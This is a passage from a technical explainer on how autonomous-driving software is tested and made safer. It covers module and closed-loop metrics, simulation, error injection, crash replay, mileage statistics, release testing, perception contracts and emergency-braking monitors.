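| Module with added noise | Runs that failed with moderate noise | Runs that failed with extreme noise |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | About 5% | 19% |
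| Prediction | 17% | 45% |
| Planning | 15% | 31% |

For prediction, moderate noise shifted points on the predicted paths by up to half a metre, and extreme noise by up to a metre. Most runs survived moderate errors, which suggests that a module can fail a strict test without endangering the car. But random noise is probably a mild challenge, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, unlike an error that persists in one direction, such as the wrong path that Uber's software kept predicting for Herzberg.

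The same study ran two existing tools that search for scenarios in which a driving system crashes, and checked the output of every module before each failure. In 47 of the 98 failures from one tool and 190 of the 265 from the other, the cause could not be attributed to a single module. Typically, several modules had made errors before the collision. These shares depend on how large a deviation counts as an error, and they may be quite different in commercial fleets because Pylot is a research system.

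### When the car's actions change what it sees

The planner's equivalent of a detection score comes from an open-loop test. This test runs the software on recorded data, so its output does not affect what happens next. The score is usually the distance between the path the software chose and the path a human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it perceives next, as they do on the road.

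Small steering errors accumulate in road tests but not in tests on recorded driving. If a car at 15 metres per second steers one degree off course, it drifts sideways by 26 centimetres every second. In a recording, every frame shows the view from the human driver's line, so the test measures the same small error each time. On the road, the car is about a metre off its line after four seconds, and the view from its cameras may be unlike anything in the training data.

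In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) were among the first to measure the gap between scores on recorded data and driving performance. They trained 45 neural networks to steer directly from camera images, scored them on recordings, and tested each on 25 trips in the CARLA driving simulator. In a town the networks had not seen, the usual measure of steering error had a correlation of only 0.39 with the share of trips completed. This figure covers only the half of the networks with the lowest errors. Excluding the rest tends to weaken the correlation, but it resembles the choice developers face, which is mainly among good candidates.

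Two driving networks had similar average errors on recorded drives. One completed most of its trips, but the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A brief mistake in a bend hardly affects an error averaged over hours of mostly straight driving.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added recordings from cameras angled to the left and right, which resemble the view from a car that has drifted off its path. This supports the explanation that ordinary recordings leave out situations caused by a car's own errors. They also added up errors over several consecutive frames, reasoning that a steady bias leads to a crash while scattered noise may not, but this predicted driving no better. Persistent errors are still dangerous, as the example of the two detectors shows, but a simple sum evidently does not capture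 them.

Dauner and colleagues found an even sharper conflict in 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, replayed traffic | Closed-loop score, traffic that reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules for following a lane and keeping a distance | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Neural network that knows only its own motion and the centre of its lane | 86 | 50 | 54 |
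| Rules that simulate 15 possible paths and pick the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |

The neural network had the best open-loop score in the main comparison, although it had no information about other vehicles. It could match a human's path closely because people mostly follow their lane at a steady speed. In closed-loop driving, its small errors built up until, in one example, it left the road. The simple rule-based planner lost points in the open-loop test partly for choosing a different lane from the human driver, though that choice may be safe.

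*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the reacting traffic may give the simple planner an unfair advantage because both follow much the same rules. This advantage could explain only part of the result, because the simple planner did almost as well when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements.

### Have better scores closed the gap?

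Newer scores predict closed-loop driving better than the old ones, although the evidence is limited. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the 2018 comparison with 82 variants of a more modern driving model on longer and harder CARLA routes. The two measures that Codevilla and colleagues had found most promising had correlations of about 0.65 in 2018, but in the new comparison their correlations with the overall driving score were only 0.22 and 0.56.

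Aich and colleagues did better by giving more weight to errors in situations where the model was uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by running the model several times with parts of the network randomly switched off and measuring how much its outputs varied. The resulting metric had a correlation of 0.69, or 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty by comparing several separately trained models. They optimised some of the metric's weights, so it may do less well on models outside their sample. On a radio-controlled car in a pedestrian plaza, a plain average of steering and speed errors predicted the driving score slightly better than their metric did.

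*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a four-second path on recorded data for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Bench2Drive tests the same systems by having them drive 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. For the eight systems with complete results on both, the ranking by overall NAVSIM score nearly matched the ranking by driving, with a correlation of 0.90. The older measure, distance from the human path, had a reported correlation of −0.36 across seven systems. The seven pairs of values in the paper give about −0.14, which suggests the older measure is even less useful than reported.

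The correlation most relevant to safety, between NAVSIM's collision component and Bench2Drive's driving score, was only 0.45. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth of eight in closed-loop driving. Bench2Drive's driving score also penalises slow driving and unfinished routes, and the study attributes SafeDrive's lower rank to its caution, so the rank does not show that it crashed more often. A high correlation with the driving score is therefore weaker evidence about safety than it appears.

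With only eight systems, the estimates are also imprecise. A rough 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.5 to 0.98 for the overall NAVSIM score and about −0.4 to 0.9 for its collision component. The overall score almost certainly carries some information about driving, but how much the collision component carries is very uncertain.

The best case for open-loop scores comes from a developer, Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on 447,000 hours of driving. As they increased the computing power for training, the error on recordings fell along a predictable curve, and the results in closed-loop simulation improved too. An open-loop score may therefore be a good guide when a company is comparing larger and smaller versions of the same design.

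This result may not carry over to other designs. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) also found that open-loop error fell steadily with more training data, but closed-loop driving did not keep improving indefinitely. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as secondary indicators. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recommends supporting any claim about a planner with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts.

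### What module tests are good for

Module tests are much better than whole-system tests at locating faults. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a bug in Apollo that left the car stuck behind an almost stationary vehicle, although it had room to overtake. The planner's decision was reasonable given its input, but the prediction module had wrongly predicted that the vehicle ahead would get in the way. Engineers could see only that the car failed to overtake, and the prediction module alone has over 29,000 lines of code. Comparing the predicted path with the vehicle's actual path would have immediately shown which module was at fault.

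Offline tests of a single module are also fast. Schreier and colleagues computed a detector's offline scores in about four minutes, but testing it on the simulated routes took three days. A team that changes its detector every day can't wait that long for each result.

Module tests catch many defects. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared offline tests, which run a network on its own, with closed-loop tests of neural networks for automated driving. Large errors in the offline tests always led to severe safety violations in the closed-loop tests, but many closed-loop violations had not shown up offline. Offline tests can therefore give a strong reason to reject a module but only a weak reason to trust the whole system.

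The high correlations that Schreier and colleagues found do not contradict this. They calculated the detection scores from the scenes each car encountered on its own simulated drives, so the scores, unlike those from a fixed set of recordings, reflected where the car's own actions had taken it. They also included half-trained detectors, which widened the range of quality and made it easier for any score to distinguish good detectors from bad ones. Every version used the same planner, so the experiment could not show how a detector would perform with a different one.

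A larger limit is that 54 kilometres of driving per detector can rank detectors by collisions only if collisions are common. A fleet with as few injury crashes as Waymo's has presumably eliminated most of the errors that detection scores measure well, and its remaining failures are more likely to involve rare combinations of conditions that hardly affect an average. A detector that detects nothing for one second in every 100 hours loses 0.0003 percent of its frames, which is too few to noticeably affect any benchmark score, but in a fleet of 1,000 cars on the road this would happen ten times an hour.

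## How can the whole system be tested before it is deployed?

In a whole-system test, engineers run perception, prediction, planning and control together and evaluate what the vehicle does. They run these tests in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. In simulation, they can stage dangers that a test car might not meet in years on real roads, but the simulation includes only what somebody modelled. Tests on public roads can expose the vehicle to conditions that nobody modelled.

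### Asking what could go wrong before testing

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, helps engineers decide what to test. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as a death, and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, find the situations in which it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for too short or too long.
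4. For each unsafe case, look for causes, including wrong, late or missing feedback.

Cruise's dragging crash involved the command "move after a collision". Step 3 raises these questions about it:

| Unsafe case | Example | Question for the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The car stays on a railway crossing after a scrape | How does the planner determine that staying is more dangerous than moving? |
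| Given | The car moves with a person underneath | What feedback shows that nobody is there? |
| Given too early | The car moves before remote staff have seen the scene | How long does it wait, and what happens if the connection fails? |
| Applied too long | The car keeps pulling over while something holds it back | Which signal stops it, and how quickly? |

For the second case, step 4 is to work out how the planner could treat the space under the car as empty. The tracker might delete a person who disappears from view, the collision module might locate the impact on the wrong side, or the underside might have no sensor coverage. These causes suggest requiring the car to stay still until a sensor has shown the person leaving. They also suggest a test in which a simulated person falls in front of the car, tracking stops, and the car must not move.

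These questions are easier to ask after the crash, but an analyst who starts from a car moving over a person does not have to imagine how the person got there. Cruise staff dismissed the actual sequence as unrealistic, so they might have left it off a list of likely scenarios. STPA does not estimate probabilities, and analysts can overlook a command or a cause. It helps engineers find better questions, but they still need tests to answer them.

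### Driving in a simulated world

A closed-loop simulator repeats the same cycle many times a second. It generates the camera images and lidar points that the car would receive at its current position, and the driving software turns them into steering and braking commands. A model of the vehicle then calculates how the car moves, and the simulator moves the other road users. Some simulators skip the sensor data and give the planner a list of the objects actually in the scene, which takes less computation but doesn't test the interface between perception and planning.

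Older simulators such as CARLA draw the scene from artificial models, much like a video game. Newer ones reconstruct real streets from recordings, but *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) points out that they work poorly on scenes unlike those in the recordings. Generative models can simulate more unusual scenes. Waymo (2026) describes one that produces matching camera and lidar data for events as rare as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant.

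In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) tested SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two systems that turn camera images into a driving path, in reconstructed scenes from the NeuroNCAP benchmark. In each test, another vehicle was stationary ahead, oncoming or approaching from the side. The collision rate was 28.0 percent for SparseDrive and 37.5 percent for DiffusionDrive. In 95.9 percent of DiffusionDrive's collisions, its perception part had detected the other vehicle.

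Seyam and colleagues therefore place the weakness in planning. But they counted a vehicle as detected if the system picked up at least half of its appearances at distances of 5 to 35 metres (a recall of at least 0.5). A vehicle detected only intermittently could meet that threshold, so some of these collisions may also have involved poor handovers.

Errors in the simulator can also cause crashes in simulation. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) ran an image-based planner 54 times against a car that cut in, approached head-on or stood still. With a standard reconstruction, which distorted the sides of the car that the original cameras had not recorded, only 12 runs ended without a collision. With a complete model of the car that followed the same movements, 34 did. The first result alone would have led testers to blame the planner for many crashes caused by distorted images.

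### Feeding the planner mistakes

Error injection tests how the rest of the system copes when perception is wrong. The tester needs a perception error model, which *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines as

PEM(*W*) = *W* + *ε*

where *W* is the true scene and *ε* the error. The paper covers three common kinds of error: random jumps, measurement noise, and a bias that stays within a limit. The tester simulates a scene, adds the error to the true objects, passes the result on, and records what the car does.

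*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applied this method at the interface between perception and vehicle control. The study simulated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 times with injected errors and 8,695 without. The runs without errors are necessary because cars can also crash with correct input. Because the errors are injected at the interface, the tester does not have to simulate their causes, such as glare or a dirty lens.

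Where a tester injects errors determines which handovers the test covers. Suppose she wants to find the weakness behind the Tempe crash. If she changes a simulated pedestrian's label every half second before it reaches the prediction module, Uber's software discards the tracking history and produces the wrong paths without further help. If she injects errors only at the planner's input, she has to think of those wrong paths herself.

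The main objection to this method is that testers fit error models to the errors they already know. A model based on ordinary recordings will not include a person who disappears under the bumper. Testers can partly address this by also injecting errors that have no known cause, such as deleting each object in turn for one frame, then three, then ten. If the car crashes only when an object is missing for ten frames, the engineers know that perception must not lose an object for that long. They still have to show that the detector meets this requirement.

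### Searching for failures

Testers cannot try every combination of traffic, road and weather, so they use software to search for the dangerous ones. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a common format for specifying the map, the car's mission, the other road users, puddles and the weather. A search program runs one scenario, measures how close the car came to a crash, changes some of the values and keeps the most dangerous versions.

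Seyam and colleagues searched for collisions using a copy of each planner's decision module that took object positions as input instead of images. This let the search adjust an attacking car's steering and acceleration without generating a new video each time. Finding 50 scenes took about 30 hours of GPU time per planner, compared with an estimated 4,300 hours for a search that rendered every candidate.

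They then retrained each planner on the scenes. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 percentage points after training on scenes designed against it, but by only 6.7 points after training on scenes designed against SparseDrive. Planners evidently differ in their weaknesses, so a fixed set of scenarios designed against an old version may miss new weaknesses in the next one.

Searches often find crashes that no driver could have avoided. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counted a collision as avoidable if, at some moment shortly before it, the car had 5 metres of space to the side or enough room to brake. Only 39.8 percent of the collisions found with CARLA's built-in driver were avoidable, compared with 84.1 percent for a learned driving system. Both figures are on the high side because the braking formula allows no reaction time. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 7.5 metres during a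 half-second delay.

Other road users can also behave implausibly in simulation. In real crashes, drivers brake harder as the collision approaches, but *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that two earlier crash-scenario generators mostly made drivers accelerate into the collision. The paper's own generator, which uses data from real crashes, reproduces the braking.

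Seyam and colleagues removed 15 percent of their scenes by rejecting any attack that the car could not clear by 4 metres after a one-second delay. This is sensible for training a planner to escape, but it would be risky as a general filter for safety tests. The woman in San Francisco landed in the robotaxi's lane only 0.78 seconds before contact. Applied from that moment, the filter would have discarded the scenario as unavoidable, although the worst mistake came after the impact.

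A search is also limited to the space its designers define, as *SPHINX* (2026) notes. If the format has no school bus with a stop arm, the search will never find a car that passes one. Records of real failures can widen the search space. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, used a language model to turn such records into tests and found failures with a budget of 20 scenarios.

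Finding many failures does not by itself make a system much safer. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing such a fault hardly changes the average risk. But in a fleet of 5,000 cars in constant use, each such fault would cause a failure about once a year, and some of these failures might be fatal.

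Zhao and colleagues also point out that scenario testing has no accepted rule for when to stop. Even after testers have covered every category on their list, they do not know how likely a crash is on a random trip, because the list does not show how often each situation occurs.

### Replaying past crashes

Crash replay tests whether new software would have avoided a past accident. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The simulator first reproduces the recorded movements up to a chosen moment. The software under test then takes control of one vehicle, while the others continue along their recorded paths.

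*TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) automatically reconstructs crashes from NHTSA reports. The program takes the road layout from an online map, uses a language model to infer where each vehicle started, and generates paths that match the report. Its public dataset contains 52 accidents reconstructed in the CARLA simulator. Developers also reconstruct crashes, and Waymo (2023) cited a reconstruction of fatal crashes as part of the evidence for its cars' safety.

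A reconstructed crash may omit what made the software fail, because NHTSA's crash reports have no field for the data passed between modules. A simulation of the Tempe crash based on such a report would include a pedestrian crossing at the right speed, but the software's label for her might never change, and even Uber's old software might then stop. Uber's replay used the original sensor data, so it is stronger evidence on this point.

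Recorded data no longer show what the car's sensors would detect once the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, and other drivers might have reacted differently to the earlier braking. Testers can simulate the sensor data and the other drivers' reactions, but the result then depends on the quality of those models.

Engineers can also prevent one crash from recurring without fixing its cause. *Bug2Scenario* varies the scenario of a known failure while trying to preserve the cause, then runs each variant to check whether the same failure occurs, a different one, or none. For the Tempe crash, the variants might change the pedestrian's speed, the lighting and the object she pushes, but still have the system's label for her keep changing.

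### How well do simulated results match the road?

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of this question. They distinguish false confidence, when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, when it fails in simulation but passes in reality. Researchers could measure both by running the same tests in simulation and on real vehicles and counting the disagreements, but few studies come close to doing this.

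Only 61 of the 235 studies used more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Three used all four, but even those do not necessarily show that a difference in the images changed the driving and that this change in driving affected the test result.

Individual comparisons give mixed results. *RealEngine* (2025) found that planning scores on simulated and real sensor data differed by about 1 percent, but the test was open-loop, so small differences could not accumulate. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) tested for accumulation by running a car's onboard software in simulated versions of 50 recorded clips and measuring its drift from the real path. Replacing recorded perception results with simulated sensor data changed the drift only slightly. The clips showed cars following or cutting in over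 distances of 110 to 180 metres on average, so this is good evidence for ordinary traffic but not for rare emergencies.

The match between simulation and reality can be much worse at the limits of a vehicle's handling. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared simulated and real stunts such as the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way. The shape of the manoeuvre transferred well, but the peak sideways acceleration in simulation was 3.5 to 11 times the real value, and the peak roll was about a tenth of the real value.

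Speed may explain much of the difference in sideways acceleration, because the simulated car reached 12.8 metres per second and the real one only 5.6. On the same curve, that alone would make the acceleration about five times as large. Speed cannot explain the difference in roll, since a faster car should lean more.

Tests that mix real and simulated parts can help. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) found that combining a small physical car's sensors with virtual elements made perception more realistic without compromising safety. The car drove indoors, so the result may not carry over to full-size vehicles.

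Even an imperfect simulator can reduce the number of real tests. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, run some scenarios both in reality and in simulation, then use the relation between the two to correct a much larger set of simulated results. With *n* paired tests, *k* additional simulated ones and a correlation of *ρ* between simulated and real scores, the variance of the estimate becomes

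(1 − *ρ*² *k*/(*k* + *n*)) × Var(*F*)/*n*

where *F* is the real score. Without the simulator, it would be Var(*F*)/*n*. If *k* is very large, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of real tests needed by about 80 percent, but a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by only 25 percent. The method estimates average performance, and Luo and colleagues stress that rare extremes and known failures need separate tests.

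Most of this evidence supports using simulators to find failures and compare versions, but not to estimate how often a fleet will kill someone. Comparing a simulation with a real test also cannot reveal that the simulation is missing something if the real test lacks it too. The simulations for ispace's lander, for example, left out a crater rim, so they could not show how the lander would handle it.

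### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

If a car causes events at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is about *e*^(−*rn*). This probability falls to 5 percent when *rn* is 3, so after *n* miles without an event, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

The US had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. An autonomous car would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is no higher. The required distance increases as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles.

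A single death raises the 2025 requirement to about 431 million miles, because the upper bound becomes 4.74/*n*. Waymo (2026) reported 270 million autonomous miles in September, close to the distance needed with no deaths. But if the Dallas crash counts regardless of fault, there has been at least one death. With exactly one, the upper bound would be about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, so Waymo's fleet could not yet pass this test, even though its estimated rate would be a third of the human one.

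Rates of more common events can be compared over far fewer miles. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so about 800,000 miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. Waymo's record on injury crashes is therefore much stronger evidence than its record on deaths, though it is less informative about the worst accidents.

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo's total rose from just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June. At that pace, a single release would need about 16 months to drive 273 million miles. The release behind the school bus problem reached most of the fleet in under a month, and its hotfix did so in less than two weeks. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that test miles support a reliability claim only for the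 version that drove them, which would reset the count at every update.

Discarding all earlier miles seems wasteful, since most of the software usually stays the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much of the earlier evidence can be applied to a new version. The calculation starts from 90 percent confidence, based on design and verification, that the original car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Given that confidence, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

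The new version then needs more miles, depending on how certain the engineers are that it is no worse than the old one:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80 percent, the new version needs more miles than the original did, because the calculation assumes the worst case that fits the engineers' stated beliefs. They have claimed only that the new version is probably no worse than the original, not that it is independently likely to be very safe.

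A change of surroundings has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of the same car moving from winter to summer driving. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then count as only about 120 summer ones, even though the engineers are 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous.

Whether miles driven before an update can count as evidence for the updated system depends heavily on confidence that the update did no harm, and those miles can't provide that confidence. Better scores for a changed module, such as the one that uses Waymo's new prediction method, are a weak reason to be 99 percent sure that the whole car is no worse.

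### Testing each new release

Developers can check an update in several ways, before and after it reaches the road:

| Method | How it works | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression testing | The new version drives a stored set of scenarios | Old failures that return, and new ones in familiar situations | Situations that nobody stored |
| Shadow running | The new version receives live data but does not control the car | Choices that differ from the current version's in real traffic | What would happen after those choices |
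| Staged release | A few cars get the update first | Frequent defects, before they affect the whole fleet | Defects too rare to appear in a few cars |
| Field monitoring | Engineers review logs, complaints and citations | Rare defects across the whole fleet | Events that nobody flags |

A regression test with a stopped school bus would have exposed Waymo's school bus problem only if it ran long enough and counted leaving early as a failure. Most of Waymo's cars seem to have stopped first, so the new version would have passed a test that ended once the car was stationary.

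Shadow running is well suited to finding this kind of defect. The old software would have kept the car still beside a bus with flashing lights while the new software planned to drive on, and the log would have recorded the difference. The plans of two versions probably differ very often in harmless details, so engineers need a way to pick out the differences that matter. Because the old version controls the car, shadow running is an open-loop test and cannot show whether the new version would have stopped again a metre later.

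A staged release would probably have been too small to help. At Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week, an update that reached 5 percent of the Waymo cars there would have led to about one violation every 13 weeks. Rarer defects are even harder to detect. If Cruise's dragging defect caused a serious collision once every 10 million miles, a first stage of one million miles would have had about a 10 percent chance of revealing it.

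Companies can still limit harm while they collect evidence by deploying in stages. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Salako and Muhammad describe a method in which a fleet expands only as its record justifies expecting a longer period without failures. They also show that records with too little detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

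One example in the paper is a safety monitor that can either allow a planned movement or intervene. A log that records only "error" does not distinguish its false alarms from the dangers it missed. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. To find out which, engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking.

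Field monitoring revealed the school bus defect only after cars had driven past children. How quickly engineers can repair such a defect depends on what the cars record. If a log shows only that a car passed a bus, the cause could be a wrong prediction, a wrong priority or a wrong answer from remote assistance, and each needs a different repair.

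## Can the interface be made safer, or removed altogether?

Engineers who find a bad handover can keep the modules and either change what passes between them or add a separate check on the result. They can also train one network to turn sensor data into a path, so that nobody has to design a handover.

### Passing on doubt

At Tempe, Uber's planner worked from one label and one predicted path at a time. A richer interface passes on several possibilities with a probability for each. Suppose the planner receives a 60 percent probability that an object will follow the next lane, 30 percent that it will stay put and 10 percent that it will cross. The 10 percent can justify slowing down, though perhaps not an emergency stop. Slowing from 20 metres per second to 15 cuts the car's stopping distance from 29 metres to 16, assuming a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared.

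If the probabilities are accurate, a planner that slows for every possibility with a 10 percent chance will slow unnecessarily nine times out of ten. If they are as overconfident as Zoox's prediction about the car in the driveway, the extra possibilities give little protection. Ten road users with three possible paths each also make 59,049 combined futures, so the planner has to drop most of them and may drop the one that happens.

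A tracker can keep an object's history by treating the label as another uncertain property of the track. A new label then changes the object's predicted motion but not the record of where the sensors detected it. Keeping the history does little harm as long as the tracker is following the right object. But if a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and the tracker treats the two as one object, the van's stationary history makes her seem slower than she is. The tracker therefore still needs a rule for when to discard the history and start again.

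A receiver that acts on timestamps and validity flags can reject messages that were safe to use. Suppose it rejects any message more than a tenth of a second old. If one message in 100,000 is harmlessly late, a module that receives ten a second will reject one about every three hours, and a truck that stopped each time would itself be a hazard. The receiver can instead extrapolate briefly from earlier messages, with a wider margin of error, and stop the truck only if the gap lasts.

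Requiring more evidence before an irreversible action makes mistaken actions less likely, but it also makes the system more likely to miss the right moment to act. Suppose a drone has two landing sensors, each independently wrong in 1 percent of checks. If either sensor alone can stop the propellers, they will stop by mistake in about 2 percent of checks in the air. If both must agree, that falls to 0.01 percent, but the drone fails to confirm about 2 percent of real landings at the first check.

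### A contract between perception and control

None of these changes shows that perception's errors are small enough for the controller that receives them. Perception contracts are an attempt to prove it. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract as a function *M* that gives, for each true situation *x*, the set *M*(*x*) of everything perception might report. Let *R* be a set of safe situations, *h*(*x*, *e*) perception's report under conditions *e* such as fog, *g*(*y*) the controller's command after report *y*, and *f*(*x*, *u*) the situation one step after command *u*. The contract must meet two conditions for every *x* in *R*:

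- **Conformance.** *h*(*x*, *e*) is in *M*(*x*) for all the conditions *e* that the contract covers.
- **Correctness.** *f*(*x*, *g*(*y*)) is in *R* for every report *y* in *M*(*x*).

If conformance and correctness both hold, a car that starts in *R* never leaves it. Conformance ensures that the contract allows the report at each step, and correctness ensures that the controller's response to any allowed report keeps the car in *R*. The same argument then applies to the next step.

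Suppose a cruise controller is safe as long as perception overstates the gap to the car in front by no more than 3 metres. For a true gap of 20 metres, the set of acceptable reports, *M*, then includes values up to 23 metres. Engineers can often prove that the controller is safe if reports stay within *M* (correctness), but they usually have to use data to check whether the reports do stay within it (conformance).

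On the road, the software has access to the report but not the true situation. Miao and colleagues therefore invert the contract. They trained a network on about 5,000 pairs of true situations and reports to estimate which situations could have produced a given report, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. If perception reports a gap of 20 metres and the true gap could be anywhere from 17 to 25, the car behaves as if the gap were 17.

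The correction was tested in the CARLA simulator on a car that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers made 54 scenarios. With true positions from the simulator, the car was safe in all 54. With camera-based perception, it left its lane or hit the other vehicle in the 45 scenarios with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and trips took on average only 2.8 percent longer than with true positions.

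In the remaining 12, the true situation fell outside the estimated set, so the proof did not apply. On new data, the set contained the true situation 91.2 percent of the time. That is respectable for a statistical estimate but poor for a guarantee, because at ten reports a second the set would miss the true situation almost once a second on average.

The results also varied with the controller. With the same perception software, the correction saved all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third. Each controller probably steered the car into somewhat different situations, where perception made different mistakes. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposes contracts as a common interface that would let engineers freely pair perception modules with controllers, but these results are a reason to test each pair anyway.

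### Monitors and emergency brakes

Perception makes mistakes so often that a car which stopped for each one would hardly move. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a monitor that reacts only to errors that endanger the current plan. It works in three steps:

1. Another program detects an inconsistency, such as an obstacle that the radar detects and the camera misses.
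2. The monitor constructs an alternative scene in which the obstacle exists.
3. It predicts how both scenes will develop, and estimates how likely the plan is to be dangerous in the alternative scene if it seems safe in the perceived one. Above a set limit, it raises an alarm.

Antonante and colleagues tested the monitor on 100 simulated scenarios with injected errors, 24 of which ended in a collision. It flagged 22 of the 24 collisions, on average 4.7 seconds ahead, and raised 5 false alarms in the other 76 scenarios. By their accuracy figures, an older method, which assumes every road user may be trying to hit the car, missed only one collision but raised about 71 false alarms.

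The test was easier than real use because its alternative scenes were the true scene with a little noise added, so the monitor started from almost the right answer. A monitor in a deployed system would have to identify which sensor was wrong.

The share of dangerous errors was also far higher than it is on the road. If only one perception error in 1,000 were dangerous, the same monitor would raise about 70 false alarms for every real one. These would be a nuisance if each alarm only made the vehicle ease off the accelerator, but they would cause crashes if each triggered an emergency stop.

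The evidence is mixed on how dangerous needless braking by Teslas is. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation of the problem in July 2026 because drivers had faced little demonstrated hazard. But a complete stop on a fast road is much more dangerous than a brief slowdown. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that had come to a complete stop on freeways before the impacts.

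An independent emergency brake is simpler than a monitor. It has its own sensor and computer, and it brakes when the deceleration needed to avoid an obstacle exceeds a limit. At speed *v* and distance *d*, that deceleration is *v*²/2*d*. With a limit of 7 metres per second squared, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second brakes when the obstacle is 16 metres away. Few drivers would wait that long to brake, so false alarms should be rare. The Volvo system that Uber had switched off is of this general type.

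The benefit depends on how independent the brake is of the main software. If the main software misses one dangerous obstacle in 1,000 and the brake misses one in 100, both will miss the same obstacle only once in 100,000, provided their errors are unrelated. That condition fails in fog that blinds both. The brake also does not help when the danger is not an obstacle ahead. It would not have kept Waymo's cars stopped beside a school bus, and a forward sensor would not have detected the woman under Cruise's robotaxi.

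Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate, AI-based onboard validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

### One network from sensors to path

In end-to-end learning, a single network produces the path directly from sensor data. One example is EMMA, a Waymo research model that Vanhoucke outlines in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*. It takes camera images, the car's recent motion and a route command such as "turn left", and returns the points the car should pass through next.

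In a modular system, engineers typically train the detector to match labelled objects and train or tune the planner separately. In an end-to-end system, they compare the final path with a good one, often a human driver's, and adjust every part of the network to reduce the difference. Many systems add the older goals to the new one, so that training minimises a sum such as

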